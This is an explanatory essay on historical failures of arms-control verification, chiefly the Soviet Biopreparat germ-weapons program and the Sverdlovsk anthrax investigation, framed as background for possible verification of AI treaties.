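# When Arms-Control Verification Failed: Biopreparat, Iraq and the A.Q. Khan Network, and What They Show About AI Treaties

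## What verification does and what it takes for granted

Arms-control verification means using evidence to judge whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. Three large weapons efforts of the late twentieth century evaded verification for years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty without inspections, and ran a huge secret germ-weapons program, much of it inside a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. Iraq pursued nuclear weapons while international inspectors visited its reactors, and after losing the 1991 Gulf War it concealed weapons programs from the United Nations inspectors who came to dismantle them. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist central to Pakistan's bomb program, sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a private network of companies and middlemen.

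Two treaties are relevant to these cases. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids nuclear weapons to all members except the five states that had tested them before 1967. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the civilian nuclear plants of the other members. Iraq had joined the NPT, but Pakistan never did. The cases also bear on whether states could verify limits on advanced AI.

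### Monitoring, judgment and response

People use "verification" for everything from taking a satellite photograph to deciding on sanctions. *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides the process into stages. The first is monitoring, the collection of data. Analysts then process and study the data, and someone decides whether a violation has occurred. The result is usually a probability. For example, SALT II, the US-Soviet missile treaty of 1979, barred either side from raising the throw-weight (roughly, the payload) of an existing missile by more than 5 per cent, and SIPRI supposed that the available techniques might establish a change that small with only about 50 per cent confidence. Officials must then decide how much the possible violation matters and what to do about it.

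In the United States, the intelligence agencies write a monitoring assessment, and the State Department signs a separate judgment on verification (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). The US-Soviet nuclear treaties had no outside body to judge compliance. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that each government drew its own conclusions from the data and took its complaints to a joint commission. They write that such conclusions are "almost always a matter of judgment".

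One dispute they recount shows that monitoring, judgment and response are separate steps. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required both sides to build any large early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward, so that nobody could use them to run a nationwide missile defense. In the early 1980s, American monitoring detected the Soviet Union building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The two sides disagreed about whether it broke the treaty, because the Soviet Union claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which was allowed. The radar had so little military value that the United States needed no countermeasure, but it still pressed the case, privately in 1983 and publicly in 1984. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

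No treaty can ensure that every violation is detected. Podvig and Woolf write that from the 1970s on, the two governments aimed to detect militarily significant violations early enough to offset them. Under that standard, detecting a violation quickly matters as much as being certain of it. The detection lag, the time from the start of a violation to evidence strong enough to act on, has to be shorter than the time the cheater needs to benefit from it.

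### Iklé's question

Early evidence is of little use to a government that will not act on it. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection alone does not deter violators, and that they must also fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, brought the argument to a wider public in January 1961 with the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?"

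*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) retraces Iklé's reasoning about what happens after a country is caught violating an arms-control treaty. Iklé found most of the possible consequences weak. He argued that international outrage fades quickly. Political and economic sanctions are hard to sustain, because the injured country may value other policies more than punishing a past violation. He then separated two kinds of military reaction. Restorative measures put the injured side back where it would have stood without the treaty. With punitive measures, the injured side gives up on negotiated restraint and rearms until the cheater is worse off than before.

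Detection deters cheating only if punishment follows. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *G* the gain from undetected cheating, and *L* the cheater's loss when caught. Cheating is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. If the injured side merely restores the balance, *L* is about zero and cheating is worthwhile at any *p* below 1, which is the position Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the injured side does nothing, the cheater keeps *G* even when caught, and *p* no longer matters. If the injured side punishes the cheater, the loss needed to deter cheating depends on the chance of detection. It must be as large as the gain when that chance is even, but a ninth of the gain is enough when the chance is nine in ten. Punishment also requires the injured side to spend money and accept a more dangerous arms race, so the threat may not be believable. Iklé was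 pessimistic for that reason.

Roberts thought that matters had improved in some respects over forty years. By 2001 the United States belonged to more than thirty arms-control measures, many with their own bodies for handling complaints, and the UN Security Council had become a court of last resort. But when a treaty has many members, a violation may threaten only the violator's neighbors, a difficulty that Iklé, writing about two superpowers, hardly had to consider. Middle Eastern members of the NPT, for example, took little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's.

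Evidence also had to persuade other governments. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many friendly governments, and this weakened the credibility of its later claims. Roberts adds that some governments must have found it easier to dispute the American evidence than to join in punishing the accused.

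### The means of monitoring

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and signal interception, which it uses to monitor other states without entering their territory. American satellites photographing Soviet missile silos are the standard example. Several treaties forbid the parties to interfere with these means or to hide things from them.

On-site inspection puts people inside the other country, as when American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missiles being destroyed under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Governments have always been wary of it because an inspector may learn things unrelated to the treaty. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground test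 from an earthquake. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

A challenge inspection is one that a state demands at short notice because it suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a member request an inspection of a plant that another member has never declared. What inspectors find depends heavily on how much the host can delay or refuse, which is one of six factors in the score that Wan, Miars and colleagues computed for 31 agreements in *Trust but Quantify*. On their scale of 0 to 100, the US-Soviet START I treaty of 1991 scores 58.69 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so the decimals mean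 little, but the gap between the two treaties is large. They also found that the politics of a negotiation explained the outlying scores better than the danger of the weapon did.

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. For example, the agency keeps tamper-proof cameras at sensitive points in nuclear plants. Safeguards depend on a distinction between declared sites, such as a research reactor that a government has reported to the agency, and undeclared sites, such as a workshop that it has kept secret.

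Much of the accounting consists of material balances, which compare what a state acquired with what it can show it used, destroyed or still holds. If a plant received 100 kilograms of plutonium and can account for only 97, inspectors cannot tell from the balance whether the missing three are in the pipes, are a measurement error or are in a bomb.

Something is dual-use if it has both permitted and forbidden uses. Daley's example is the fermenter, a tank for growing microorganisms, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

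### Four verification assumptions

Monitoring can catch cheating in time only if certain assumptions hold, whether or not the treaty's drafters stated them. The three cases test four of these assumptions.

Verification depends on cheating leaving signs that outsiders can see. The Krasnoyarsk radar was easy to see because it was enormous, and it was in the wrong place. But in satellite images, a building where fermenters grow germs for weapons can look just like a vaccine plant, and this helped hide the Soviet biological weapons program for years.

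Verification works only if inspectors look in the right places. They can account for every gram of uranium in a declared reactor and learn nothing about the building next door. Before 1991 the IAEA worked mainly at sites that governments had declared, and Iraq did its secret nuclear work outside the agency's view.

For verification to work, proof of a violation has to bring a response, as Iklé's point implies. Cold War critics of arms control thought it plainly would not. *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, listed among the field's false assumptions that a complaint to the joint US-Soviet commission would get a satisfactory answer. Krasnoyarsk is some evidence against their view, though the Soviet Union gave up very little there. Iraq is the harder test because the Security Council had already ordered it to disarm.

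Verification works only if governments control the technology. Treaties bind states, and they affect private firms and individuals only through the laws that states pass and enforce. Khan's customers bought from businessmen in several countries, through a non-state channel that no arms-control agreement had been designed to monitor.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Even where all four assumptions hold, evidence varies in strength, and a government has to decide how much is enough to justify an accusation. It may miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Governments made both errors about Iraq, a few years apart.

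SIPRI calls the trade-off between false alarms and missed violations unavoidable. An agency that intercepts radio traffic and listens only for a short list of words will waste little time on innocent messages, but it will miss incriminating ones that use other words. A longer list catches more of both. O'Neill (1991) explains in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that, more generally, requiring more evidence before an accusation lowers the chance of a false alarm but also the chance of catching a real violation. A government that always accused its partner would never miss a violation, but its treaty would collapse. For this reason O'Neill objected to the American practice, current in 1979, of grading a monitoring system only by its probability of detection, without its rate of false alarms.

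Two analysts can also read the same evidence differently without either being irrational. Let *p* be the probability of cheating that an analyst assumed beforehand, *h* the probability of seeing this evidence if the other side is cheating, and *f* the probability of seeing it if the other side is innocent. Then the probability of cheating, given the evidence, is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose an alarm goes off in 76 per cent of cases where there is cheating and 10 per cent of cases where there is none, figures that O'Neill uses for an imaginary test. When it goes off, an analyst who had put the chance of cheating at 50 per cent will raise it to 88 per cent, while one who had put it at 10 per cent will raise it to 46. Arguing further about the alarm will not close that gap, because it comes from their different starting estimates.

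Better monitoring can reduce both missed violations and false alarms. O'Neill's imaginary test replaces a poorer one that caught 30 per cent of violations and gave false alarms 20 per cent of the time. In a game where the inspected state knows which test it faces, the better test lowers the probability that it cheats from 53 per cent to 12 per cent. Yet the inspecting government is less sure what an alarm means, putting the chance of guilt at 50 per cent, compared with 63 per cent under the poorer test. It knows that the inspected state now has less reason to cheat, so it is more inclined to suspect a false alarm. The game's payoffs are invented and its exact figures don't apply elsewhere, but the reasoning is an argument against judging a monitoring system by how little doubt it leaves.

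### What the technology allows

How much monitoring can improve depends partly on what is being monitored. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe observe that nearly all military technology has civilian counterparts, so calling a technology dual use explains little. They ask two further questions about each technology.

One factor is how easily monitors can tell an object's military use from its civilian use. This depends on what the object looks like, whether the military and civilian versions need different factories, where and how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert one version into the other. Monitors have to get closer when the uses are harder to tell apart.

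The other is integration, meaning how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. The more integrated the technology, the more a country risks revealing when it lets monitors in. An inspector at an isolated uranium plant learns little beyond how the country handles uranium, but an inspector at a plant whose equipment and methods serve half of an industry may also learn trade secrets and what the country could produce in a war.

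Vaynman and Volpe applied the two properties to twenty-four weapons technologies and the attempts to limit them:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: limits that satellites could largely monitor | Warships and aircraft: limits with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no limits |

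A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. At the time, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both, and the talks failed when Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos while the space rockets were still on open pads, so Washington dropped its demand for inspections and the two sides signed their first limits.

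The comparison holds other things equal, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, and the politics of each negotiation also mattered. The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward case for them because it exists in their lower right-hand box, which they call a "dead zone" for arms control. They treat it as an exception that fits their theory because its verification problems left it badly flawed. A skeptic could answer that a theory that predicts no treaty should not get credit for a weak one. Still, the treaty is weak in the way they would expect. Biotechnology required close inspection but made it hard for governments to accept, and they got their ban by leaving inspection out.

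## A ban without inspections and the Soviet decision to break it, 1969 to 1989

Before the Biological Weapons Convention, the main law on germ warfare was the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It banned the use of poison gas and germs in war but did not stop states from making or storing them. Disarmament conferences usually dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. Britain separated them on July 10, 1969, when it submitted a draft treaty on biological weapons alone.

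According to the negotiating history in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a treaty in September covering both chemical and biological weapons. The Soviet delegate warned that a ban on biological weapons alone might speed up the chemical arms race. The United States sided with Britain. Biological weapons looked like an easier problem than gas, which armies had used in modern war and many states stocked to deter others from using it. Those states would not give it up without reliable assurance that everyone else had done the same.

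On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced all biological warfare and ordered the Defense Department to plan the disposal of its germ weapons. In February 1970, he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Canada, Sweden and Britain declared that they had no biological weapons.

The talks made no progress until March 30, 1971, when the Soviet bloc changed its position and proposed a treaty limited to biological weapons and toxins. The two superpowers then worked out a common text and submitted identical drafts on August 5. That text left out the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a statement to the US Congress by an arms-control scholar who spent years interviewing Soviet weapons scientists.

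The UN General Assembly commended the treaty in December 1971 by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls were inadequate. China took no part in the negotiation, refused to sign and called the treaty a "sham", objecting that it did not ban chemical weapons.

### Why Washington accepted it

Nixon's government closed the American germ weapons program partly because it thought the weapons had little military use. It also relied on nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. American officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse access to inspectors, as it had in the missile talks of 1964. If they had insisted on inspections, they would probably have had no treaty. The United States was already giving up its germ weapons on its own, so it seemed to give up nothing more by accepting an unverified Soviet promise.

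This reasoning had two weaknesses. Nuclear weapons might deter Soviet leaders from using germ weapons, but gave them no reason to stop making them. And the Americans' low opinion of germ weapons offered protection only if the Soviet General Staff shared it.

The Senate took more than two years to approve the convention because its Foreign Relations Committee first wanted to settle whether the Geneva Protocol covered herbicides and tear gas. Iklé, by then running the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, testified on both agreements in December 1974. The Senate approved the convention unanimously a few days later, and it entered into force on March 26, 1975.

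### What the text required

Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins unless medical, defensive or other peaceful work justifies both the kind and the amount. It also forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes. The article lists no banned germs and sets no limits on quantity, so new science cannot make the ban obsolete and vaccine makers can keep the dangerous organisms they need. But this makes legality depend on purpose. The same culture can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons laboratory, so a monitor would have to find out what its owners meant to do with it. Because the treaty no longer banned research, a government could also do much preparatory work before it clearly broke the treaty.

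Article II gave members nine months to destroy what they held or convert it to peaceful purposes, but they did not have to let anyone observe. In January 1976 the heads of all US federal departments certified to President Gerald Ford that their departments had complied. The convention did not require these certifications, and no foreign government had any right to check them.

Article V obliges members to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems, directly or through the United Nations. It does not set up a standing commission of the kind that handled complaints under the US-Soviet nuclear treaties, and it gives nobody the right to inspect facilities.

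Under Article VI, a member that suspects another of a breach may complain to the UN Security Council. The Council may then start an investigation, and members promise to cooperate with it. As a permanent member of the Council, the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself. The complaint is also supposed to include all possible evidence. Because the treaty has no monitoring, the accuser can get that evidence only from its own spies and satellites, whose abilities it may not want to reveal. Article VII promises assistance to a member only after the Council has decided that a violation put that member in danger.

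### The decision to expand

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons program since 1928. By the late 1960s it was making little progress, and some senior officers thought it was a waste of money in the nuclear age. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits two men with saving it. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a gifted biochemist who rose quickly in the Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party and became one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor, ran the existing program and was its chief advocate in the General Staff.

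Ovchinnikov knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind. Under Stalin and Khrushchev the state had suppressed genetics in favor of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology. Western scientists, meanwhile, were learning to move genes from one organism to another. In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that the country had to apply the new biology to weapons for its defense, with state support on the scale of the Soviet atomic bomb project. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the program, who had heard about the memorandum from friends in the Academy but had not read it.

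Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971, within weeks of the General Assembly's vote for the convention. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971, though he reports that a top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat. The head of Ovchinnikov's old institute has mentioned further decrees in 1973, 1981 and 1985. The Russian government still keeps the documents secret, so historians cannot settle the date or say who spoke for and against. The Soviet Union signed the convention on April 10, 1972, with the expansion approved or under way, and the program became illegal when the convention took effect in 1975.

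### Ministries, institutes and standby plants

Leitenberg lists four main parts of the expanded program: facilities belonging to the ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health, and the new, nominally civilian Biopreparat. The Agriculture Ministry worked on weapons against crops and livestock. Biopreparat did research and development and actually reported to the military's 15th Directorate, a new branch of the General Staff that Smirnov headed until 1985. The Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that coordinated weapons production, supplied the whole program and became essential to it.

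Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across the four parts, plus a military test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives a slightly larger total of five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. That total includes institutes of the Academy of Sciences, which also did ordinary science, so some of the difference may come from which institutes were counted as part of the program.

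Estimates of the program's staff run to tens of thousands and are even harder to compare, because some cover Biopreparat alone and others the whole program. They also depend on whether they include people who made ordinary medicines at a plant with a secret wartime role, or technicians who never knew what their work was for. Outsiders have no payroll to check, and the former employees who supplied most of the information each knew only part of the organization.

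At least seven or eight of the plants were mobilization plants, meant to start production when the government expected a major war. Leitenberg writes that together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of the order. This reduced the need for a large peacetime stockpile, which would have been the most incriminating evidence anyone could find. It also exploited a weak point in the treaty. Article I forbids producing germs for weapons but doesn't limit the capacity to produce them, and a standby plant can sit idle or make something harmless in peacetime.

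### Concealment as an institution

Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend", and Biopreparat's was convincing because much of it was true. The Soviet Union had a large civilian industry that used microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein, so another organization in that field needed little explanation. In 1974 the government issued a further edict promoting biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, which created a real civilian program alongside the secret one. Scientists, equipment and money could move into biology without suggesting a weapons program.

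Biopreparat had a second cover story behind its commercial one. Anyone who learned that the military was involved could be told that the work was for defense, which the convention allows. This was partly true, because Biopreparat did defensive research as well as offensive research. Russian governments under Vladimir Putin have said that the entire Soviet program was defensive.

The scientists also needed a justification. Those who worked in the secret laboratories and later gave interviews all recalled compulsory briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude.

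Strict compartmentalization limited what any one person could give away. The program had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons were legal. Access required an "F clearance", which very few officials held at the time of the decision. Even Biopreparat's managers knew little about how the leadership made its choices or how the armed forces meant to use the weapons.

Zilinskas found a sign of this secrecy in an American study of Soviet military planning. Its researchers interviewed former high-level Soviet planners and analysts between 1990 and 1993, yet the word "biological" never appears in the study's two volumes. Some of the people interviewed may have known of the program and kept quiet. Whether or not they knew, a foreign government could have talked at length to well-placed Soviet strategists and learned nothing about it.

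Secrecy also protected the program from the country's own leaders. Brezhnev disliked military questions and left them to his defense minister, and the Politburo exercised little oversight. Soviet military intelligence often gave the General Staff exaggerated figures for American forces, and the General Staff passed them on to the Politburo to win money for weapons.

The habit continued after Brezhnev. Leitenberg writes that military officials regularly lied to Mikhail Gorbachev and the Politburo about the program. Politburo papers from November 1986 use the euphemism "Special Problems" for it and include a proposal to destroy the weapons stocks but keep everything else. The destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. Despite the officials' lies, the 1986 papers show that Gorbachev knew the Soviet Union had an illegal offensive program, and he later denied its existence to Western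 leaders.

This matters for Article V, which relies on governments to consult honestly. A Soviet diplomat who told an American colleague that there was no program might have been lying or sincerely repeating what he had heard in Moscow. The American could not tell which, and the assurance was no more useful to him if it was sincere.

### What satellites could see

American satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings despite this secrecy, and the pictures could show a plant's size, fences, power supply and gate traffic. But the tanks were indoors, and whether a plant violated Article I depended on what they held and why. Large fermentation halls were normal in a country that grew microbes for medicine and protein, and a lawful defensive laboratory could also have had fences and guards. A plant on standby in peacetime had no weapons production to observe.

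Even the test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island, which was remote and plainly military, was ambiguous, because the armed forces tested protective equipment there as well as weapons.

American intelligence on the program was correspondingly poor. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whose 900-page history appeared in 2012, as finding the declassified US intelligence "meager and often of dubious value" for the 1970s. They thought it only a little better for the 1980s. They add that an unknown number of reports remain classified, so the agencies may have known more than the public record suggests. But they learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists than from the declassified files, which supports the view that human sources could reveal what photographs could not. An accident in 1979 produced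 a visible sign of the program, an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, but the West had no senior insider's account until Pasechnik defected in October 1989.

### Soviet motives

No one has yet fully explained the decision. The 2012 history leaves open why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons and against whom it meant to use them, and the best available accounts come from scientists who had no part in the decision.

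Those scientists largely agreed on Ovchinnikov's role. Several said that he cared little for biological weapons themselves and saw them as a way to gain influence and money for biology. He is said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that the Central Committee would refuse money for ten drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The 1974 edict did spread the new biology through civilian science, as he had wanted. This account fits the evidence about how the idea reached the Soviet leadership. It does not explain why the generals accepted the idea, and the people who give this account knew the Academy better than the General Staff.

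Zilinskas reconstructs the generals' reasoning from what is known of their planning. Around 1970 they believed the United States was ahead in strategic weapons, and they habitually tried to match any new American technology. They also worried about China, which had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969 and could station enormous numbers of men there. He suggests they thought disease could be used against the survivors of a nuclear war, in America and elsewhere.

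The weapons the Soviet Union built fit poorly with the American part of that idea. Leitenberg points out that the delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and he found no evidence of a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles. He concludes that the targets must have been Europe and China. Many of the scientists also named China, though none had seen a war plan. The planners of 1971 may have hoped for a longer range than the engineers achieved.

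Domestic politics may have contributed to the Soviet decision. Brezhnev was seeking better relations with the West against some opposition, and a new secret weapon would have reassured doubters. He reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country would go along with the capitalists for a while but continue its massive military programs.

Soviet leaders also had good reason to think they would get away with breaking the ban, and Zilinskas includes the prospect of secrecy among the factors behind the decision. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, so they gave up deterrence in return for surprise and the appearance of keeping the treaty. In Iklé's terms, they were unlikely to be detected and had little to lose if caught. The United States had destroyed its own germ weapons and could not easily rearm in kind, and Moscow could veto Security Council action against it.

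### Disbelief and the American deception

Many people in the Soviet program seem to have believed that the United States was cheating too. They had some grounds for suspicion. The American chemical and biological program was real in 1967, when a secret Soviet decree called for preparations to match it. In 1970 a US Army journal ran an article on "ethnic weapons" that might one day harm some populations more than others. In the Soviet press, such an article would have meant official approval, and Soviet officers probably read the American one the same way. After Nixon closed the program, the theory became that its work had moved to universities and private companies.

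Visits did not dispel Soviet suspicion. Soviet officials led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviet Union had already decided to expand its program, so the visit cannot have caused that decision. But it does show a drawback of leaving out inspections, one that Washington had apparently not considered. The United States had complied and had let journalists watch the destruction of its stocks, but it had no accepted procedure for proving to a suspicious government that it had nothing left.

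From 1965 the FBI and the US Army also fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they used a double agent to send messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. According to Leitenberg, other parts of the government did not know about this. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

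Historians differ over how much harm the deception did, and Leitenberg's own emphasis has shifted. According to the Federation of American Scientists, his 2012 book with Zilinskas calls the operation "a horrendous mistake" and says that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger passage, which says that false beliefs about American work may have led to a massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax program. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He said that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American messages, that Soviet intelligence never located the supposed program, and that his interviews with former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior weapons scientists supported this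 conclusion.

These reasons are weaker than his conclusion. The papers begin fifteen years after the decision, when nobody needed to repeat the original case for the program. Officials who served under Gorbachev may not have known what persuaded Brezhnev's generals. Failing to find an American program would not have reassured people who assumed it was well hidden, and stopping the messages did not take back the ones that had already arrived. The operation also ran during the same months that Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case.

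But his conclusion may still be right. The Soviet program was four decades old when the messages began, and Smirnov wanted to keep it whatever the Americans did. Ovchinnikov argued that American scientists could soon make new kinds of weapon, and he could have based this on published research without a double agent's help. In Zilinskas's view, senior intelligence officials probably knew that the Americans had really disarmed but did not necessarily pass this on. If so, false evidence of American cheating was useful to the program's supporters for persuading skeptical colleagues, but they had plenty of other arguments.

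## How the Soviet program came to light, 1979 to 2026

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. American officials concluded that spores had escaped from the city's military microbiology laboratory. If they were right, the Soviet armed forces had been handling anthrax in a form that people could inhale far from the building, and the Soviet government would have to explain why.

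Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals gave a different explanation later that year. They described an anthrax outbreak among livestock south of the city and said that people had fallen ill after eating contaminated meat or touching sick animals.

### The tainted-meat story

Outsiders could not easily dismiss this explanation. Anthrax had circulated among the region's animals since before the 1917 revolution, and it killed sheep and cattle there in the spring of 1979. Local officials had also acted as if meat were the cause, putting up posters warning against uninspected meat and confiscating and burning it at highway checkpoints.

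Pathologists could test the story by finding out how the victims had caught the disease, since eating anthrax spores infects the gut and inhaling them infects the lungs. But the KGB had confiscated the hospital records.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, repeatedly asked Soviet officials to let independent scientists into Sverdlovsk. In 1986 they invited him to Moscow instead, to meet four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of the physicians toured the United States in 1988 and reported 96 cases, of which 79 were intestinal and 17 were skin infections, with all 64 deaths among the intestinal cases. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall that those of them who attended the American meetings thought "a plausible case had been made". They still wanted to see autopsy evidence and to know where the victims had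 been.

### Mapping the victims

Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and returned in August 1993. The team reconstructed the missing records from other sources. The Russian government had used KGB files to list 68 people who had died, so that it could compensate their families. Local pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies. The researchers also read gravestones and old hospital lists, and interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead.

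The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed the interviews, which were meant to establish where each patient had been before falling ill. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients. It mapped each of them where they had probably spent their days in the first week of April, which meant the workplace for most people and the home for pensioners and night workers. Fifty-seven fell within a narrow strip about four kilometers long that ran from the military laboratory, Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients worked outside the strip but lived in it.

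Five of the 57 helped to date the release. They did not live or regularly work in that part of the city, but had attended army reserve classes at a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday, April 2. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever again that month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later. Livestock died in six villages farther south along the same line, up to 50 kilometers from the laboratory.

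The victims had been along the path of one day's wind, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced. Russian pathologists also published autopsy findings showing that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson and colleagues concluded that an airborne release from Compound 19 on April 2 had caused the outbreak. Meselson called it "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

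A Russian official who headed the committee President Boris Yeltsin had set up to oversee chemical and biological disarmament had objected that a leak from Compound 19 would have caused far more cases near the compound than farther away. The researchers answered that a cloud spreads out as it thins, so it reaches more people, though each inhales less. They also did not know exactly where people inside the military compounds had been that day.

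The study's more important limit, which it acknowledged, was that it could not establish what Compound 19 had been doing with anthrax. Officials there told Russian journalists that they had been working on a better vaccine, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows, and that they knew of no leak. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a later review, describes the site as an anthrax production plant and repeats the usual account of the accident, in which workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The map shows that the Soviet government lied about the outbreak, but showing that it had also broken the treaty required knowledge of what went on inside the compound.

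### Yellow rain

On September 13, 1981, while the Sverdlovsk charge was still unproved, U.S. Secretary of State Alexander Haig made another. He told the Berlin Press Association that the Soviet Union was supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker 2001) treats the affair as a lesson in how to handle suspected violations.

The accusation rested partly on refugees' accounts of a yellow substance falling from the sky. Meselson and other scientists argued that the yellow spots on leaves and rocks were wild honeybee droppings. The Reagan administration nevertheless included the charge in its first report to Congress on Soviet violations, in 1984, and repeated it in later reports up to 1987. By then, Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson were writing in *Yellow Rain* that the whole story had collapsed. Most of the available evidence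 now suggests that there was no toxin attack.

The same administration was also making the Sverdlovsk accusation, which was correct. A foreign government without access to American intelligence had no good way to tell the sound accusation from the unsound one, and Roberts noted that yellow rain made American claims less credible. In O'Neill's formula, *f* is the chance that an accusation will appear when the accused is innocent. A false alarm gives other governments reason to raise *f*, and they will then put less weight on the next accusation, even if the evidence for it is better.

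Meselson's record shows how hard the American charges were to judge. He doubted both for several years, and he was right about the toxins. On anthrax, he took the Soviet doctors' account seriously, but he kept asking for data that could prove it wrong and published the data when he got them.

### Pasechnik's defection and Gorbachev's denials

Vladimir Pasechnik ran the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, part of the nominally civilian organization Biopreparat. He defected to Britain in late October 1989 and became Western governments' first senior witness to the program's purpose.

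David Kelly, a British government microbiologist, was the only person to take part in all the later visits to Soviet, Russian, American and British sites. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), he writes that the United States and Britain had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence on the program by the mid-1980s, but that Pasechnik made the case credible enough to reach the top of both governments. Kelly rates the earlier intelligence more highly than Leitenberg and Zilinskas do, perhaps because he had seen reports that remain secret, but he agrees with them that an insider's testimony was decisive.

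In mid-March 1990 the two governments jointly protested to Moscow and asked it to end the program. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen more times between May 1990 and July 1991 when President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher or their senior officials raised the subject with Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister. Gorbachev, who knew about the program, repeatedly denied that it existed.

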